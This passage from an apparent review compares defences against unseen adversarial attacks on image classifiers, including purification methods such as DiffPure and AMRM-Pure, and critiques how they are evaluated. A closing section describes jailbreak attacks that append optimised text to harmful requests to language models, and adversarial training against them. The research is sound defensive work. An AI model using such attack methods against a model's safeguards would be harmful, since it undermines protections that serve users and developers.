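Variation regularisation trains on the same attack but adds a penalty on variation, which is how far the network's outputs can move within the attack budget. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, a CIFAR-10 network trained only on L2 attacks, without the penalty, had 88.5% accuracy on clean images and 66.7% under the training attack, but only 0.3% when the attacker could choose among that attack and several unseen ones. A moderate penalty raised this last figure, but only to 9.3%. It also raised accuracy under the training attack to 68.9% and lowered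 clean accuracy to 85.8%.

A defender can also wait for new attacks and retrain. Dai and colleagues fine-tune the network whenever someone reports an attack, using a similar penalty meant to make the network more robust to future attacks. For a network first trained on the Kaleidoscope attack, which overlays polygons, a strong penalty raised mean accuracy over twelve attacks from 34.6% to 43.3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 88.1% to 72.0%. Retraining also can't stop the images that an attacker submits before anyone notices the attack.

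### Cleaning the image first

Purification leaves the classifier unchanged and uses a generative model, a network that has learned what ordinary images look like, to remove the perturbation. DiffPure, a 2022 method, adds random noise to the image and then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and, ideally, the perturbation with it. Its training includes no attacks, so every attack is unseen.

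*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a generative model that hides some patches of an image and reconstructs them from the rest. Small perturbations make these reconstructions much worse, because the model starts to use unrelated parts of the image. The defence therefore adjusts the pixel values step by step within a limit, much as a PGD attack does, but to reduce the reconstruction error. It then passes the image to the classifier. A stronger version also fine-tunes the generative model on L-infinity attacks against the whole system.

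Dou and colleagues give the following accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | L1, 12 | L2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM, a diffusion purifier tuned on L-infinity attacks | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| *AMRM-Pure*, tuned on L-infinity attacks | 65.1% | 73.6% |

These results would be remarkable. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, the CIFAR-10 network trained on L1 attacks scored 51.7% at the same L1 budget. Against L2 attacks, the best classifier in Tramèr's 2022 survey reached 66% at a radius of only 0.85.

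The L2 figure is uncertain because Dou and colleagues report 73.6%, 69.6% and 75.5% in different places for what they describe as the same defence, classifier and L2 budget. These figures span about 6 points, while sampling error on the 512 test images is only about 2. The L2 test is also fairly close to the training attack, since an L2 change of 1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by less than 5 brightness steps. The L1 test is a more demanding check of transfer, but the paper reports its result only once.

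Attack strength matters more than these discrepancies. The next table shows the accuracy of the tuned version within the L-infinity budget of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Approximate gradients (BPDA) | 85.4% |
| AutoAttack with exact gradients | 75.8% |
| PGD with exact gradients, 200 steps, averaged over 20 random runs | 62.1% |

BPDA replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation, usually by treating the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this is nearly accurate for blurring and JPEG compression, which change a clean image little, but fails for diffusion purifiers, which alter even clean images considerably. The high accuracy of diffusion purifiers under BPDA is therefore a sign of a poor attack.

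Dou and colleagues rightly use the strongest of the three attacks for most of their results. They also tried an attack that keeps the reconstruction error low while fooling the classifier, and found it weaker. But they tested gradient-free attacks only in L-infinity, and gradient-free attacks in L1 exposed the weakness that Maini and colleagues found. The paper's theorems concern the reconstruction error and do not bound the classifier's mistakes.

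Purifiers are slow, which makes them hard to test thoroughly. The tuned version took 29.7 seconds with batches of 32 CIFAR-10 images on a data-centre graphics card, or almost a second per image if that time is for one batch. At that speed, the 4,000 purifier runs in the strongest attack take about an hour per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. *Keep It Real* (2025) warns that gradients being hard to compute does not make a defence robust, and that defences often look stronger than they are until someone designs an attack for them.

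Cleaning methods that need less computation can lose most of their accuracy when the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested some on images of web-shop pages that an AI agent has to read. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who didn't know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With a little random noise added instead, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but drops of this size are well beyond what chance would explain.

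### The methods side by side

| Method | What it assumes about the unseen attack | Rejects? | Cost of a prediction | Tested by outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAT | Low confidence extends beyond the training budget | Yes | One pass through the network | Yes, and its measured robustness fell sharply |
| CARL | It triggers the abstain class | Yes | One pass | Yes, by Pang and colleagues |
| *ATRO* | It triggers the rejection function | Yes | One pass, plus the rejection function | Yes, by Pang and colleagues |
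| Rectified confidence | The extra output stays accurate | Yes | One pass, plus a small extra network | None known |
| Verifier | It doesn't fool both networks | Yes | One pass through each of two networks | None known |
| MSD | It resembles one of the trained norms | No | One pass | Yes, by Stutz and colleagues |
| Perceptual training | People would barely notice it | No | One pass | Unclear |
| Variation regularisation | It moves the outputs little if the training attack does | No | One pass | None known |
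| Continual updating | Someone will report it | No | One pass, plus retraining for each new attack | None known |
| *AMRM-Pure* | It disturbs the relations between patches | No | Almost a second per image | None known, though stronger attacks have lowered the figures of earlier purifiers |

Nobody can rank these methods from the published figures, because the tests and metrics differ. On CIFAR-10, the L2 budget is 0.5 for Pang and colleagues and for Maini and colleagues, 1 for Dou and colleagues, 2 for Stutz and colleagues, and 3 for Vashagh and Razavi-Far. Accuracy on accepted images ignores the images a system rejected, so 70% with a rejector may be a worse result than 65% without one. The verifier's figures count only attacks that had already fooled the classifier. The attacks also differ, and a better search can lower a defence's score by tens of points, as happened with CCAT.

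The closest to a fair comparison is on CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget of 12 and no rejection. L-infinity training scored 16.0%, MSD 53.0% and *AMRM-Pure* 65.1%. But MSD was trained on L1 attacks, and *AMRM-Pure* has not yet been tested against the kind of L1 attacks that MSD withstood.

### Language models

Developers of language models face a similar problem, because they can't list every prompt that might make a model misbehave. In 2024, Casper and colleagues tested latent adversarial training on images and text. This method perturbs the network's internal signals instead of its input, so developers don't need an example of the failure they want to prevent. It usually did better than ordinary adversarial training, both on clean data and on kinds of attack held out of training.

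*Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (2025) is closer to the test with a larger budget. The attacker appends a string of optimised text to a harmful request, and the model trains on short strings and is tested on longer ones. Attacks succeeded more often as the ratio of the square root of the test length to the training length grew, consistent with the paper's bound. Training on short strings therefore protected against considerably longer ones.

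These experiments provide little evidence about rejecting low-confidence inputs. A language model's refusal resembles such a rejection, but refusing is the correct response to a harmful request, even if the request is disguised. An altered image of a panda still has a correct label, which a classifier fails to give when it rejects the image.
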